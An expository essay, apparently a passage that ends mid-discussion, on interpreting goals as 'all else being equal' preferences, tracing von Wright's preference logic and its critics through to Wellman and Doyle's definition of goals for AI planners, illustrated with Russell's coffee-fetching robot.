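# Goals as preferences "all else being equal", from von Wright's logic to AI planning

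## Two ways to read "fetch me a coffee"

In artificial intelligence, a goal is a condition that a machine is supposed to bring about, such as a parcel being at the depot, a block being on the table, or Harriet having a coffee. Planning programs usually treat a goal as a test that each possible outcome either passes or fails, and they look for actions that lead to a pass. A rival account treats a goal as a comparison, so that wanting coffee means preferring having it to not having it when everything else is the same, which philosophers and economists call *ceteris paribus*. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic on preferences of that kind in 1963 and returned to it in 1972. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle used the idea to define what a goal means in AI planning.

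In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes a case where the two accounts give different results. Harriet, at a filling station in the desert, sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee. The station has none, so Robbie travels at three miles an hour to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later with the dried-out remains of a cup. Meanwhile, the station's owner has kept Harriet well supplied with iced tea and Coca-Cola.

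Robbie has succeeded by the pass-or-fail test, since any sequence of actions that ends with Harriet having coffee counts as a solution. Russell adds that such a robot would typically also have a way to rank solutions, perhaps by the time taken, the distance travelled, or the cost and quality of the coffee. This doesn't help Harriet, because the ranking only compares ways of getting coffee. Staying at the station without coffee isn't a solution, so it is never compared with them.

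Russell then considers the comparative reading, which he credits to Wellman and Doyle and, before them, to von Wright. On this reading, Robbie learns from the order that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all other things being equal. This gives him no reason either to make the trip or to stay. Stale coffee after ten days without a robot differs from no coffee with the robot at hand in a good deal besides the coffee, and Harriet has not told Robbie how she weighs the other differences. If he is to stay, he needs some further clue, such as what people normally mean when they ask for coffee.

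### Outcomes, preferences and plans

To state the difference exactly, we need some terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares, and Ω is the set of all outcomes. Wellman and Doyle let an outcome be either the state of the world at the end of a plan or the whole history of the world over the agent's lifetime. If outcomes record only whether Harriet ends up holding a cup, they omit the ten days, so no preference over outcomes can depend on those days. Wellman and Doyle therefore require Ω to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect.

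A *proposition* is the set of outcomes in which a statement is true. For example, "there is coffee" is the set of all outcomes with coffee. An *attribute* is one respect in which outcomes can differ, such as whether there is coffee or how much money is left.

A *preference order* ranks outcomes, with ω ≿ ω′ meaning that ω is at least as good as ω′. If ω′ ≿ ω also holds, the two are tied and the agent is indifferent between them. Otherwise, the agent strictly prefers ω. The ranking must be transitive, so if ω ≿ ω′ and ω′ ≿ ω″, then ω ≿ ω″. An order is *complete* if it ranks every pair of outcomes, ties included, and *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked. A tie is different from a missing ranking, because someone who ranks tea and coffee equally has judged that either will do, while a waiter who has never met her doesn't know how she ranks them. Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent's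 own preferences are complete and treat goals as partial information about them.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a plain ranking, only the order of the numbers matters. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, point out that any transformation that keeps larger numbers larger gives another utility function for the same ranking. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore carry the same information as scores of 1, 20 and 4,000.

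A *plan* is a course of action, and a *planner* is a program that searches for one. If the world is predictable, each plan leads to a single outcome, and the agent should prefer the plan with the better outcome. If chance plays a part, each plan leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent needs preferences over those distributions too. The coffee example below assumes a predictable world.

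### The goal-state partition

A classical planner needs less than a preference order over outcomes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the standard arrangement for a predictable environment, in which the program receives a cost function and a goal criterion and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. The criterion divides outcomes into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. This *goal-state partition* does not distinguish between outcomes within either part.

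Wellman and Doyle object that the partition gives no basis for choosing among plans that all reach the goal, and no guidance when no plan does. If Robbie can get to the coffee machine either by walking round Harriet's vase or by knocking it over, both plans reach the goal, and the partition doesn't distinguish between them. If the coffee has run out, coming back empty-handed and wrecking the kitchen in search of more both fail, and the partition treats them as equal. Wellman and Doyle think this problem affects planning in all realistic situations, because actions have uncertain effects and people can get part of what they want.

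Designers of planners knew this, and many of them added evaluation functions, numerical scores that steer the search towards better plans. Wellman and Doyle grant that these scores add guidance but object that they have no agreed meaning, so a designer has no standard for checking whether a given score serves the agent's purposes. They still want to keep goals, because a goal narrows the search and gives the planner a simple test for when to stop, whereas full decision-theoretic calculation seems to require a lot of computation. They would use goals as an easily computed approximation to preferences, which requires knowing what preferences a goal approximates. In planners, a goal marks both the desirability of a condition and a commitment to pursue it. Their account covers only desirability, so they call it partial.

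The obvious way to turn the partition into a preference is to say that a pass is better than a fail. If coffee and no coffee are the only outcomes, any utility function that assigns coffee a higher number will work. Wellman and Doyle use a stock character of AI, the hungry monkey, to show what happens when there are more than two outcomes. In the traditional puzzle, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull's *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II: The Hungry Monkey* (1977) was an early attempt to use utility functions to weigh competing strategies for reaching goals.

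Suppose the monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that satisfy this goal still differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it has, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel along the way and, Wellman and Doyle add, whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many without them. A monkey that attends only to having bananas will probably do much worse than it could, but an analyst who judges success by the goal alone would find nothing irrational in its behaviour.

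Wellman and Doyle only partly accept that even chess comes down to pass or fail. A chess program has to compare positions in the middle of a game, before anyone has won, so it has to use graded values, and the right measure is the probability of winning. Having only two outcomes is also a simplification, because a game can end in a draw, or matter more or less depending on its place in a tournament.

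### Eight outcomes and twenty-eight pairs

In a small example, we can count the preferences each reading commits Harriet to. Suppose outcomes differ in three yes-or-no attributes: whether there is coffee, whether Harriet's money is spent, and whether her vase is broken. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of outcomes to compare.

Suppose first that every outcome with coffee is better than every outcome without it. Four outcomes have coffee and four lack it, so this ranks 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The other 12 pairs, in which both outcomes have coffee or both lack it, stay unranked. One of the 16 rankings puts coffee with the money spent and the vase broken above no coffee with the money and the vase both safe, which few people would accept. Robbie's trek through the desert depends on this kind of ranking.

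The ranking is sometimes correct. Suppose coffee is worth 10 points to Harriet, keeping her money 3 and an intact vase 4, and that the points add up. The worst outcome with coffee then scores 10 and the best one without it scores 7, so all 16 rankings are correct. Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks, whose 1990 work Wellman and Doyle discuss, had proposed a repair along these lines, with bounds on how much utility can vary inside each part of the partition. But if the vase is an heirloom worth 40 points, coffee with a broken vase scores 10 or 13, no coffee with an intact vase scores 40 or 43, and four of the 16 rankings are false. Wellman and Doyle reply more generally that when objectives compete, variation in the other things that matter can exceed any fixed bound. I think the example supports them, because a robot that has heard only "fetch me a coffee" can't know how much Harriet values the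 vase.

The reply is persuasive in Robbie's case because a robot that has heard only "fetch me a coffee" cannot tell which sort of vase is in the room.

The sweeping reading causes more trouble once Harriet has a second goal, such as keeping the vase intact. Under the coffee goal, coffee with a broken vase ranks above no coffee with an intact vase, provided the money is kept in both cases. Under the vase goal, the ranking is reversed. If "above" means strictly better, Harriet has contradicted herself. If it means "at least as good", the two outcomes are tied, whatever she actually feels about coffee and vases.

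Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that this happens generally. When there are several logically independent goals, and every outcome that satisfies a goal ranks at least as high as every outcome that does not, only three grades remain: total success, partial success and total failure. If keeping the money is a third goal, six of Harriet's eight outcomes are partial successes and tie. Once Robbie has fetched the coffee and broken the vase, he could throw her money away without making the outcome any worse. In Doyle and Wellman's more everyday example, if high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones in this sense, and short hours better than long, then a well-paid job with long hours must be exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours.

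The comparative reading ranks far fewer pairs. It compares two outcomes only when they agree on the money and on the vase, which leaves four pairs out of 28:

| Preferred outcome | Outcome ranked below it |
|---|---|
| coffee, money kept, vase intact | no coffee, money kept, vase intact |
| coffee, money kept, vase broken | no coffee, money kept, vase broken |
| coffee, money spent, vase intact | no coffee, money spent, vase intact |
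| coffee, money spent, vase broken | no coffee, money spent, vase broken |

All four rankings were already among the 16, so the comparative reading adds none and drops twelve, including the four that are false in the heirloom case. The four remaining rankings are true whether the vase is worth 4 points or 40, as long as Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee in each of the four circumstances.

The drawback is that 24 pairs have no ranking, including some that Robbie will meet on any ordinary errand. If coffee costs money, he has to compare getting coffee and spending money with getting no coffee and keeping the money. As Russell notes, a robot that knows nothing about how Harriet values the two can't tell whether the trade is a good idea. Wellman and Doyle's first complaint against the partition also still applies to the coffee comparison alone, which gives Robbie no reason to walk round the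 vase when either route gets the coffee. But Harriet can now add that she prefers an intact vase to a broken one, all else being equal. That settles the choice of route without forcing a tie between the coffee and the vase.

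## Von Wright's logic of preference

Philosophers studied comparisons of this kind decades before anyone used them to define a planner's goals. The usual starting point is *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) by the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén. He added two connectives to ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for statements and ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". He wrote p > q for "p is better than q" and p ≡ q for "p and q are equally good". He wanted to know which formulas hold whatever statements p and q stand for.

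Halldén developed two theories because "equally good" has two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), p and q are equally good in Theory A if whatever is better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for worse. In Theory B, they are equally good whenever neither is better than the other, so any two states are comparable. In Theory A, comparability is one of fourteen optional postulates. In both theories, "better" is asymmetric (if p is better than q, then q is not better than p) and transitive.

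### Preferences between changes

Von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) adopted much of this. His preferences hold between states of affairs, such as there being coffee. A state of affairs is a proposition, since many different outcomes can share it. According to Cvetković's *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems* (1994), von Wright chose states because he held that preferences between objects or between actions reduce to preferences between states. "Coffee rather than tea" is ambiguous until the state is specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* notes that a customer may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, while a merchant may prefer stocking coffee to stocking tea. Von Wright also tied every preference to a particular person at a particular time.

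Von Wright then divided preferences by whether they rest on a reason. Someone who prefers claret to hock (a red wine to a white one) because claret is better for her health has an *extrinsic* preference. If she just likes the taste more, her preference is *intrinsic*. Von Wright's logic concerns intrinsic preferences. Liu (2010), in *Von Wright's "The Logic of Preference" revisited*, observes that the 1963 book raises reasons for preference and changes in preference but explores neither thoroughly.

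What does it mean to prefer one state to another when a person could have both, or neither? Von Wright answered by asking which changes she would rather see from where she now stands. Suppose p is having a dog and q is having a cat:

| What she has now | She prefers a dog to a cat if she would rather |
|---|---|
| a dog and a cat | lose the cat than lose the dog |
| a dog only | stay as she is than exchange the dog for a cat |
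| a cat only | exchange the cat for a dog than stay as she is |
| neither | get a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog |

In every row she compares the same two outcomes, a dog without a cat and a cat without a dog. Ordinary speech is less precise. A cat owner who says she prefers dogs may mean that she would like a dog as well, and would never give up the cat. On von Wright's account, she has then expressed a different preference, for a dog over no dog, keeping the cat in both cases.

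### The five principles

Von Wright's system is based on five principles. In the table, → means that the left side implies the right, and ↔ means that each side implies the other.

| Principle | Statement |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | (p > q) → ¬(q > p) |
| Transitivity | (p > q) ∧ (q > r) → (p > r) |
| Expansion | (p > q) ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q) |
| Disjunctive distribution | (p ∨ q) > (r ∨ s) ↔ each of (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) and (q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) is better than each of (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r) and (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s) |
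| Amplification | (p > q) ↔ (p ∧ r > q ∧ r) ∧ (p ∧ ¬r > q ∧ ¬r), where r is a new letter |

Asymmetry and transitivity come from Halldén, and so does expansion, which is the dog-and-cat table in symbols.

Disjunctive distribution breaks a preference involving "or" into separate comparisons. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) illustrates a simpler version with travel: a person who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to each of them. Von Wright's own version looks complicated because he applies expansion at the same time. Each side of the comparison must exclude the other, so flying is compared with taking the bus and not flying, and so on. Two options on each side require four comparisons.

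Amplification expresses the condition "all else being equal". Let r be any proposition that isn't part of the preference. Someone who prefers p to q must prefer p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r. She need not have a preference between p without r and q with r. In van Benthem and colleagues' example, someone prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. Amplification requires her to prefer the raincoat both when she has her boots in either case and when she has them in neither. She remains free to choose the umbrella with boots over the raincoat without them.

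This condition is demanding because a single circumstance in which the preference fails violates it. A man who usually prefers red wine to white does not prefer it when the red is poisoned and the white is not. If r is "the red wine is poisoned", one half of the amplified formula is false, and so "red is better than white" is false too. Preferences based on health can fail in the same way. The claret drinker will stop preferring claret if she starts taking a medicine that reacts badly with it.

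The strictness also complicates indifference. Suppose Harriet prefers coffee to tea in the morning and tea to coffee in the evening. Neither preference holds in all circumstances, so neither coffee > tea nor tea > coffee is true, although she is not indifferent at any hour of the day. Von Wright therefore distinguished two relations, as Cvetković explains. Weak indifference, which Harriet has, is only the absence of a preference in either direction. Strong indifference, or value-equality, requires that she not prefer p-without-q to q-without-p, or the reverse, under any circumstances. Only strong indifference lets her substitute one thing for the other in a preference. If coffee is better than water, and tea is equal in value to coffee, then tea is better than water. With weak indifference the inference can fail, for instance if she finds tea worse than water before noon.

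### Testing a formula

Von Wright used these principles in a procedure for checking whether a formula is true by logic alone, not as axioms from which to prove theorems. The formula may combine preferences with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it may not contain a preference about a preference. Expansion, distribution and amplification break each preference down into comparisons between full descriptions, which specify whether each letter in the formula is true or false. Asymmetry and transitivity then show whether the formula could be false.

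Take Harriet again, with c for "there is coffee" and v for "the vase is intact". Does it follow from her two goals that she prefers coffee to a broken vase? In symbols, the formula to test is

(c > ¬c) ∧ (v > ¬v) → (c > ¬v).

Expansion turns the conclusion into (c ∧ v) > (¬c ∧ ¬v), which compares coffee and an intact vase with no coffee and a broken one. It leaves the two premises as they are, because "coffee and not no-coffee" is just coffee. There is no "or" in the formula, so distribution has nothing to do. Amplification then fills in the letter that each premise lacks:

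- c > ¬c becomes (c ∧ v) > (¬c ∧ v) and (c ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ ¬v).
- v > ¬v becomes (c ∧ v) > (c ∧ ¬v) and (¬c ∧ v) > (¬c ∧ ¬v).

If the premises are true, coffee with an intact vase is better than coffee with a broken vase, which is better than no coffee with a broken vase. By transitivity, the conclusion is then also true, so the formula is a law of the logic.

If the conclusion is instead c > v, "coffee is better than an intact vase", it expands to (c ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ v). The premises rank both of these states below coffee with an intact vase and above no coffee with a broken one, but they don't rank the two against each other. The formula is therefore not a law, and Harriet with her heirloom is a counterexample. The conclusion v > c doesn't follow either. Two goals held in von Wright's sense do not determine which one should be given up when they conflict.

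The same procedure recovers the four rankings of the coffee example. Let m stand for "the money is kept". Starting from c > ¬c, amplification by m gives two comparisons, and amplification of each of those by v gives four:

- (c ∧ m ∧ v) > (¬c ∧ m ∧ v)
- (c ∧ m ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ m ∧ ¬v)
- (c ∧ ¬m ∧ v) > (¬c ∧ ¬m ∧ v)
- (c ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬v)

Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of comparisons, so k other attributes give 2ᵏ comparisons, while the sweeping reading gives 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ. With ten other attributes, that is 1,024 comparisons versus more than a million.

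### Why the extra letter must be new

In most logical systems, a law remains a law when any formula replaces one of its letters, but this isn't true of amplification. If p replaces r, the second half of the principle becomes (p ∧ ¬p) > (q ∧ ¬p). Harriet would have to compare a state in which there both is and isn't coffee with one in which there is tea but no coffee. No outcome fits the first description, so there is nothing for her to like or dislike.

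Amplification also makes it impossible to rank three mutually exclusive outcomes consistently, if logically equivalent statements can be substituted for each other. Suppose Harriet ranks three such outcomes, A above B and B above C. If we apply amplification to A > B with A as the extra letter, the second half requires "A and not A" to be better than "B and not A". Since B excludes A, "B and not A" is equivalent to B, so a contradiction is better than B. If we then apply amplification to B > C with B as the extra letter, the first half requires B to be better than "C and B", which is impossible, so B is better than a contradiction. All contradictions are logically equivalent, so substituting one for the other violates asymmetry.

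Von Wright's logic avoids this problem by requiring that the extra letter not occur in the preference being amplified. The amplification principle therefore works only under a restriction on how people write formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why many later axiom systems for preference keep the other four principles and omit amplification.

### Worlds within a horizon

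The 1963 system had rules for handling formulas but little account of what makes a preference between two states true. Von Wright supplied one in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972). He began with a ranking of possible worlds, which serve as complete outcomes, and limited it to the worlds within the subject's "preference-horizon", the range that her preferences cover. This ranking determines her preferences between states. A preference for p over q is *holistic*, and holds ceteris paribus, if there is a corresponding preference between any two worlds that differ only in those two states. For coffee against no coffee, with money and the vase as the only other matters in view, the pairs of worlds are the four listed above.

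The change of foundation moved the "all else equal" condition from the rules for letters to a statement about worlds, which makes its requirements easier to see. Later logicians kept this approach. Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) and the modal logic of van Benthem and colleagues both derive preferences between states from a ranking of complete alternatives.

The 1972 paper also replaced transitivity as a basic assumption. Cvetković reports that von Wright instead assumed a "Principle of Value Comparability": if x is better than y, then for any z, x is better than z or z is better than y. Transitivity follows because, if x > y and y > z, comparability gives x > z or z > y, and asymmetry rules out z > y, leaving x > z. Under this principle, the absence of preference behaves like equality in value, so the system no longer needs two kinds of indifference.

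Comparability is a reasonable requirement for preferences between worlds, but holistic preferences between states don't meet it. Suppose coffee is always worth 10 points to Harriet, while music is worth 40 during a party and −40 when the baby is asleep. Coffee is better than no coffee in every circumstance, so comparability would require either that coffee be better than music or that music be better than no coffee. Coffee is not better than music, because at a party she would rather have music without coffee (40 points) than coffee without music (10). Music is not better than no coffee either, because when the baby is asleep, music and coffee together score −30, while having neither scores 0. Von Wright accepted that holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but don't rank states in a single line from best to worst. He blamed much of the confusion in earlier work on a failure to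 notice this.

Von Wright left open how to compare states when, even with the surrounding circumstances fixed, more than one world may contain a given state. "A hot drink", for example, could be coffee or tea. Cvetković quotes two definitions of preferring a state s to a state t. The stricter one requires every world with s and without t to be better than every world with t and without s. The more lenient one requires that some world with s be better than some world with t, and that no world with t be better than any world with s. If Harriet is to have exactly one drink, likes coffee more than water, and likes tea and water equally, then she prefers a hot drink to water under the lenient definition but not under the strict one. Von Wright found both definitions reasonable and thought that logic could not decide between them.

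### Objections to disjunctive distribution

The hot-drink case is a problem for distribution, one of the five principles. Distribution implies that if Harriet prefers "coffee or tea" to water, she also prefers tea to water, which she does not. Anyone who adopts the lenient definition therefore has to give up distribution, at least the inference from a preference for a disjunction to a preference for each of its parts.

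Bengt Hansson's *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* (1968) examines several axioms that distribute preference over "or". Hansson proved some of their consequences and judged these consequences too peculiar to fit the notion of preference the axioms were meant to capture. In his view, preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever.

Distribution also seems to fail in ordinary cases. Someone buys a lottery ticket, knowing that she will either win or lose, and prefers this to not buying one. By distribution, she prefers losing to not buying a ticket, which is false of almost every gambler. Von Wright can answer this example because his 1963 book separates preference without risk from preference under uncertainty. The gambler is weighing the chance of winning against the chance of losing, which requires probabilities, rather than treating "win or lose" as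 a state whose every version must satisfy her.

A harder case involves no chance at all. "There is coffee" is logically equivalent to "there is coffee and the vase is intact, or there is coffee and the vase is broken". If Harriet's goal c > ¬c is rewritten in this way on both sides, it becomes

(c ∧ v) ∨ (c ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ v) ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬v),

and distribution breaks it into four comparisons, one of which is (c ∧ ¬v) > (¬c ∧ v). Coffee with a broken vase now beats no coffee with an intact one. This is the sweeping reading again, derived from a goal that was supposed to hold only when all else is equal. The contradiction between her coffee goal and her vase goal comes back with it.

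A defender of the 1963 system can reply that the rewriting is illegitimate. Amplification holds constant only the matters that a preference does not mention, so writing the vase into the formula removes it from the things held constant. Van Benthem and colleagues notice a similar effect when they add a new condition to one side of a preference. The reply works, but it means that two statements that are true in exactly the same outcomes can't always be substituted for each other, so someone who reports a preference has to be careful about what she mentions.

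Opinion on the principle has stayed divided. Cvetković reports that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1967) devised a semantics (a rule for when formulas are true) in which every axiom of von Wright's system holds except one direction of distribution, the step from the separate comparisons back to the whole. In the semantics of van Benthem and colleagues, their simpler version of distribution holds in both directions.

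### Happy Americans and stones

Contraposition is the rule that if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. It is a theorem of Halldén's Theory A and an axiom of his Theory B, and in von Wright's logic it follows from expansion. "Coffee is better than a broken vase" expands to "coffee and an intact vase are better than no coffee and a broken vase." "An intact vase is better than no coffee" expands to the same comparison. A critic who rejects contraposition must therefore reject expansion too.

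The American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected both in 1966. Their example against contraposition, which Cvetković reproduces, compares the existence of happy Americans with the existence of stones. The existence of happy Americans is better, they argue, because it entails pleasure and no displeasure, while the existence of stones entails neither. By contraposition, the absence of stones would be better than the absence of happy Americans. But neither absence entails pleasure or displeasure, so Chisholm and Sosa see no difference in value between them.

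Chisholm and Sosa gave counterexamples to both directions of expansion. Let p be the absence of three happy Greeks, and q the presence of two unhappy Romans. Then p is better than q, since q contains something bad and p does not. Expansion would require p-without-q to be better than q-without-p. But p-without-q has no Greeks or Romans, while q-without-p has three happy Greeks and two unhappy Romans, and Chisholm and Sosa judged the latter to be better. For the other direction, let p be the existence of stones and q the absence of happy Americans. Stones together with happy Americans are better than neither, so the expanded comparison is true, but the existence of stones is not in itself better than the absence of happy Americans.

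Von Wright replied in 1972 that criticism of the principle as counterintuitive had "failed to convince" him. A fuller answer can be drawn from his paper, where he traces logicians' disagreement to several concepts of preference that they had not kept apart. Chisholm and Sosa take each state by itself and ask how much pleasure or displeasure its existence entails. Von Wright asks which of two worlds a person would rather have when the worlds differ only in the two states being compared. On his approach, "no three happy Greeks" is not better than "two unhappy Romans", because the choice is between a world with all five people and a world with none of them. The examples show that expansion fails for value considered in isolation, but not that it fails for holistic preference.

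Another critic, the logician R. E. Jennings, whose work van Benthem and colleagues cite, concluded that expansion is a principle of choice and not of preference. A person choosing between a dog and a cat will end up with one and without the other, so she has to compare exactly the two states that expansion picks out. A person who merely likes dogs more than cats doesn't have to make that comparison. Jennings's restriction matters little for a machine that has to decide what to do.

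The question of whether value has a zero point underlies the dispute with Chisholm and Sosa, and von Wright took it up at the end of the 1972 paper. He considered calling a state *good* if a person holistically prefers it to its contradictory, so that p is good when p > ¬p. By that test Harriet's coffee is good, and so is her not having toothache, although many people would call the latter only the absence of something bad. Von Wright conceded that the definition conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He thought a more satisfying one would need a valueless state or world to compare all others with, and he looked for it in G. E. Moore's idea of an "empty" world. The comparison p > ¬p requires no zero point, since Harriet can prefer coffee to no coffee without deciding whether a world with coffee is good.

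## Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal

Von Wright wrote preferences as formulas, and the letters in a formula determined what had to stay equal. Wellman and Doyle instead described each outcome by a list of attribute values, a method from decision theory. "All else being equal" then means that one attribute changes while the others keep their values.

### Framings, goals and strict goals

A *framing* is a chosen way of describing outcomes by a list of attributes. Formally, it is a function φ from Ω to A₁ × … × Aₙ, the set of all lists that take one value from each of n attributes. For Harriet's errand, one such list is (coffee, money kept, vase broken). The function must be one-to-one, so that different outcomes get different lists. The framing is *exact* if every list describes a possible outcome. Harriet's framing is exact because all eight lists do. If nobody ever gave coffee away,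 the two lists that combine coffee with unspent money would be impossible, so the framing would not be exact.

To test whether a proposition γ is a goal, Wellman and Doyle divide the list into two parts and write φ = ⟨α, β⟩. The part α records whether γ is true. The part β, the *residual*, records everything else, which for Harriet's coffee is the money and the vase. If b is a value of the residual, then (γ, b) is the outcome with that residual in which γ is true. The definitions are:

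- goal(γ, φ): for every b, (γ, b) ≿ (¬γ, b), provided that both outcomes are possible.
- GOAL(γ, φ), or γ is a *strict goal*: goal(γ, φ) is true and goal(¬γ, φ) is false.

So γ is a goal if having it is at least as good as lacking it, whatever the rest of the outcome is. For a strict goal, having γ must also be strictly better than lacking it for at least one residual. To see why, suppose goal(¬γ, φ) is false. Then for some residual b, (¬γ, b) is not at least as good as (γ, b). Since the order is complete, (γ, b) is strictly better.

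We can check this on three versions of Harriet. For all three, keeping the money is worth 3 points and an intact vase is worth 4. The first always gains 10 points from coffee. The second gains nothing from coffee if the vase is broken, because she is too upset, and the third feels worse if she drinks coffee while upset. Each cell gives the score with coffee, then the score without it.

| Residual | Coffee always adds 10 | Coffee adds 0 if the vase is broken | Coffee subtracts 5 if the vase is broken |
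|---|---|---|---|
| money kept, vase intact | 17, 7 | 17, 7 | 17, 7 |
| money spent, vase intact | 14, 4 | 14, 4 | 14, 4 |
| money kept, vase broken | 13, 3 | 3, 3 | −2, 3 |
| money spent, vase broken | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | −5, 0 |
| Is coffee a goal? | yes | yes | no |
| Is it a strict goal? | yes | yes | no |
| Does she prefer coffee in von Wright's sense? | yes | no | no |

If someone never cares whether they have coffee, then having it and not having it would both be goals, but neither would be a strict goal.

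If nobody gives coffee away, the two rows where the money is kept no longer count, because Robbie can't get coffee without spending the money. The definition then compares coffee with no coffee only when the money is gone in both cases. It does not cover the choice Robbie would face between buying coffee and keeping the money. So whether a proposition is a goal can depend on the framing and on which outcomes are possible.

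Wellman and Doyle also point out that the definition applies to each residual separately, so an agent can use it with whatever it knows about its situation. If Robbie finds the vase already broken and the money gone, only the comparison for that residual matters.

### Goals that sometimes stop mattering

Doyle and Wellman describe the definition in their later logic of desire as very similar to von Wright's, but the second version of the Harriet example shows an important difference. Von Wright's amplification principle requires coffee to be strictly better in every circumstance, so Harriet's indifference when the vase is broken means that she does not prefer coffee in his sense. Wellman and Doyle allow a goal to make no difference in some circumstances, as long as its opposite is never preferred.

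Many everyday goals meet only this looser condition. A spare tyre is useful if the driver has a puncture and makes no difference otherwise. (Its weight uses fuel, but fuel is part of the residual and is held equal in the comparison.) A walker may want both a paper map and a working phone, although either one makes the other unnecessary. The tyre, the map and the phone are strict goals in Wellman and Doyle's sense, but von Wright's condition excludes them. His condition suits things a person values in any circumstances, such as being free of pain. That fits his decision to confine his logic to intrinsic preferences, since something wanted only as a means stops mattering when there is no use for it.

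A raincoat satisfies neither condition if its owner likes wearing it in the rain and dislikes wearing it in the sun.

Under the looser condition, if Robbie achieves a strict goal and changes nothing else, he knows only that he has not made things worse. Under von Wright's condition, he would know that he had improved them.

### Preferential independence

The definition is closely related to preferential independence, a condition in multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that builds preferences over whole outcomes from preferences over their attributes. An attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if the ranking of its values stays the same whatever values the others are fixed at. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, illustrate this with someone who cares about wealth and fame. If he prefers being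 rich to being poor whether he is famous, anonymous or infamous, then wealth is preferentially independent of fame.

Under the usual definition of preferential independence, a strict preference can't turn into indifference when the other attributes change. Coffee is therefore preferentially independent for the first version of Harriet but not for the second, although it is a strict goal for both.

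Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. *Utility independence* is a generally stronger condition, which requires that the ranking of gambles over one attribute not depend on the values of the others. Suppose the fame-seeker always ranks famous above anonymous above infamous. When he is poor, he values these at 10, 3 and 0 points. An even chance of fame or infamy is then worth 5 on average, so he would give up anonymity for it. When he is rich, he values anonymity at 7 and refuses the gamble. His attitude to risk has changed even though he still ranks the three values in the same order.

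Doyle and Wellman note that the two conditions coincide for a single attribute with only two values, because there is no middle value whose worth could shift. If Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, she also prefers a higher chance of coffee to a lower one, with the rest held fixed.

### Goals that come in degrees

The same definition extends to graded attributes such as cost. Wellman and Doyle require only that the values have an order along which preference increases, or at least never decreases, all else being equal. For cost, that order usually runs from higher to lower. Harriet wants her coffee neither scalding nor cold, so its temperatures might be ordered by how close they are to 60 degrees. If she wants it hot in winter and iced in summer, no single order works for both seasons.

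Haddawy and Hanks use a ceteris paribus condition of this kind in their model, where satisfying a goal more fully is better than satisfying it less fully. In one of their cases, delivering more rocks to a depot is never worse. Three tons are better than two, although anything under two tons is useless.

Even this limited information can rule out plans. In their tomato-delivery problem, a truck can drive to the farm and stop there, or it can stay at the depot. Neither plan delivers any tomatoes, and driving to the farm uses fuel. A planner given only a preference for using less fuel, whatever the size of the delivery, can reject the trip.

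Graded attributes can also produce pass-or-fail goals. Wellman and Doyle discuss the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 theory of "satisficing", in which a goal is a threshold for a satisfactory result. "Coffee for at most £3" is such a goal. It is easy to check, but a £1 coffee and a £3 coffee satisfy it equally. Wellman and Doyle accept thresholds as a way to save effort, but judge them by the underlying preference for lower cost.

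### Two grades of utility

Most planning research gave goals a simpler meaning, assigning a high utility to every outcome that satisfies the goal and a low one to every other outcome. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan's success depended only on whether it reached the goal.

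This approach has advantages. A goal formula is short, and a planner can match it against the effects of actions to find relevant actions. The planner also does not have to consider what happens after the goal is reached.

When outcomes are uncertain, the approach leads to a simple rule: choose the plan most likely to reach the goal. To compare this rule with decision theory, we need *expected utility*, the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If success is worth H, failure is worth L, and a plan succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

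pH + (1 − p)L = L + p(H − L).

Since H is greater than L, the plan with the highest probability of success also has the highest expected utility. Haddawy and Hanks showed in 1990 that choosing the plan most likely to succeed is guaranteed to agree with expected utility only for utility functions with these two values.

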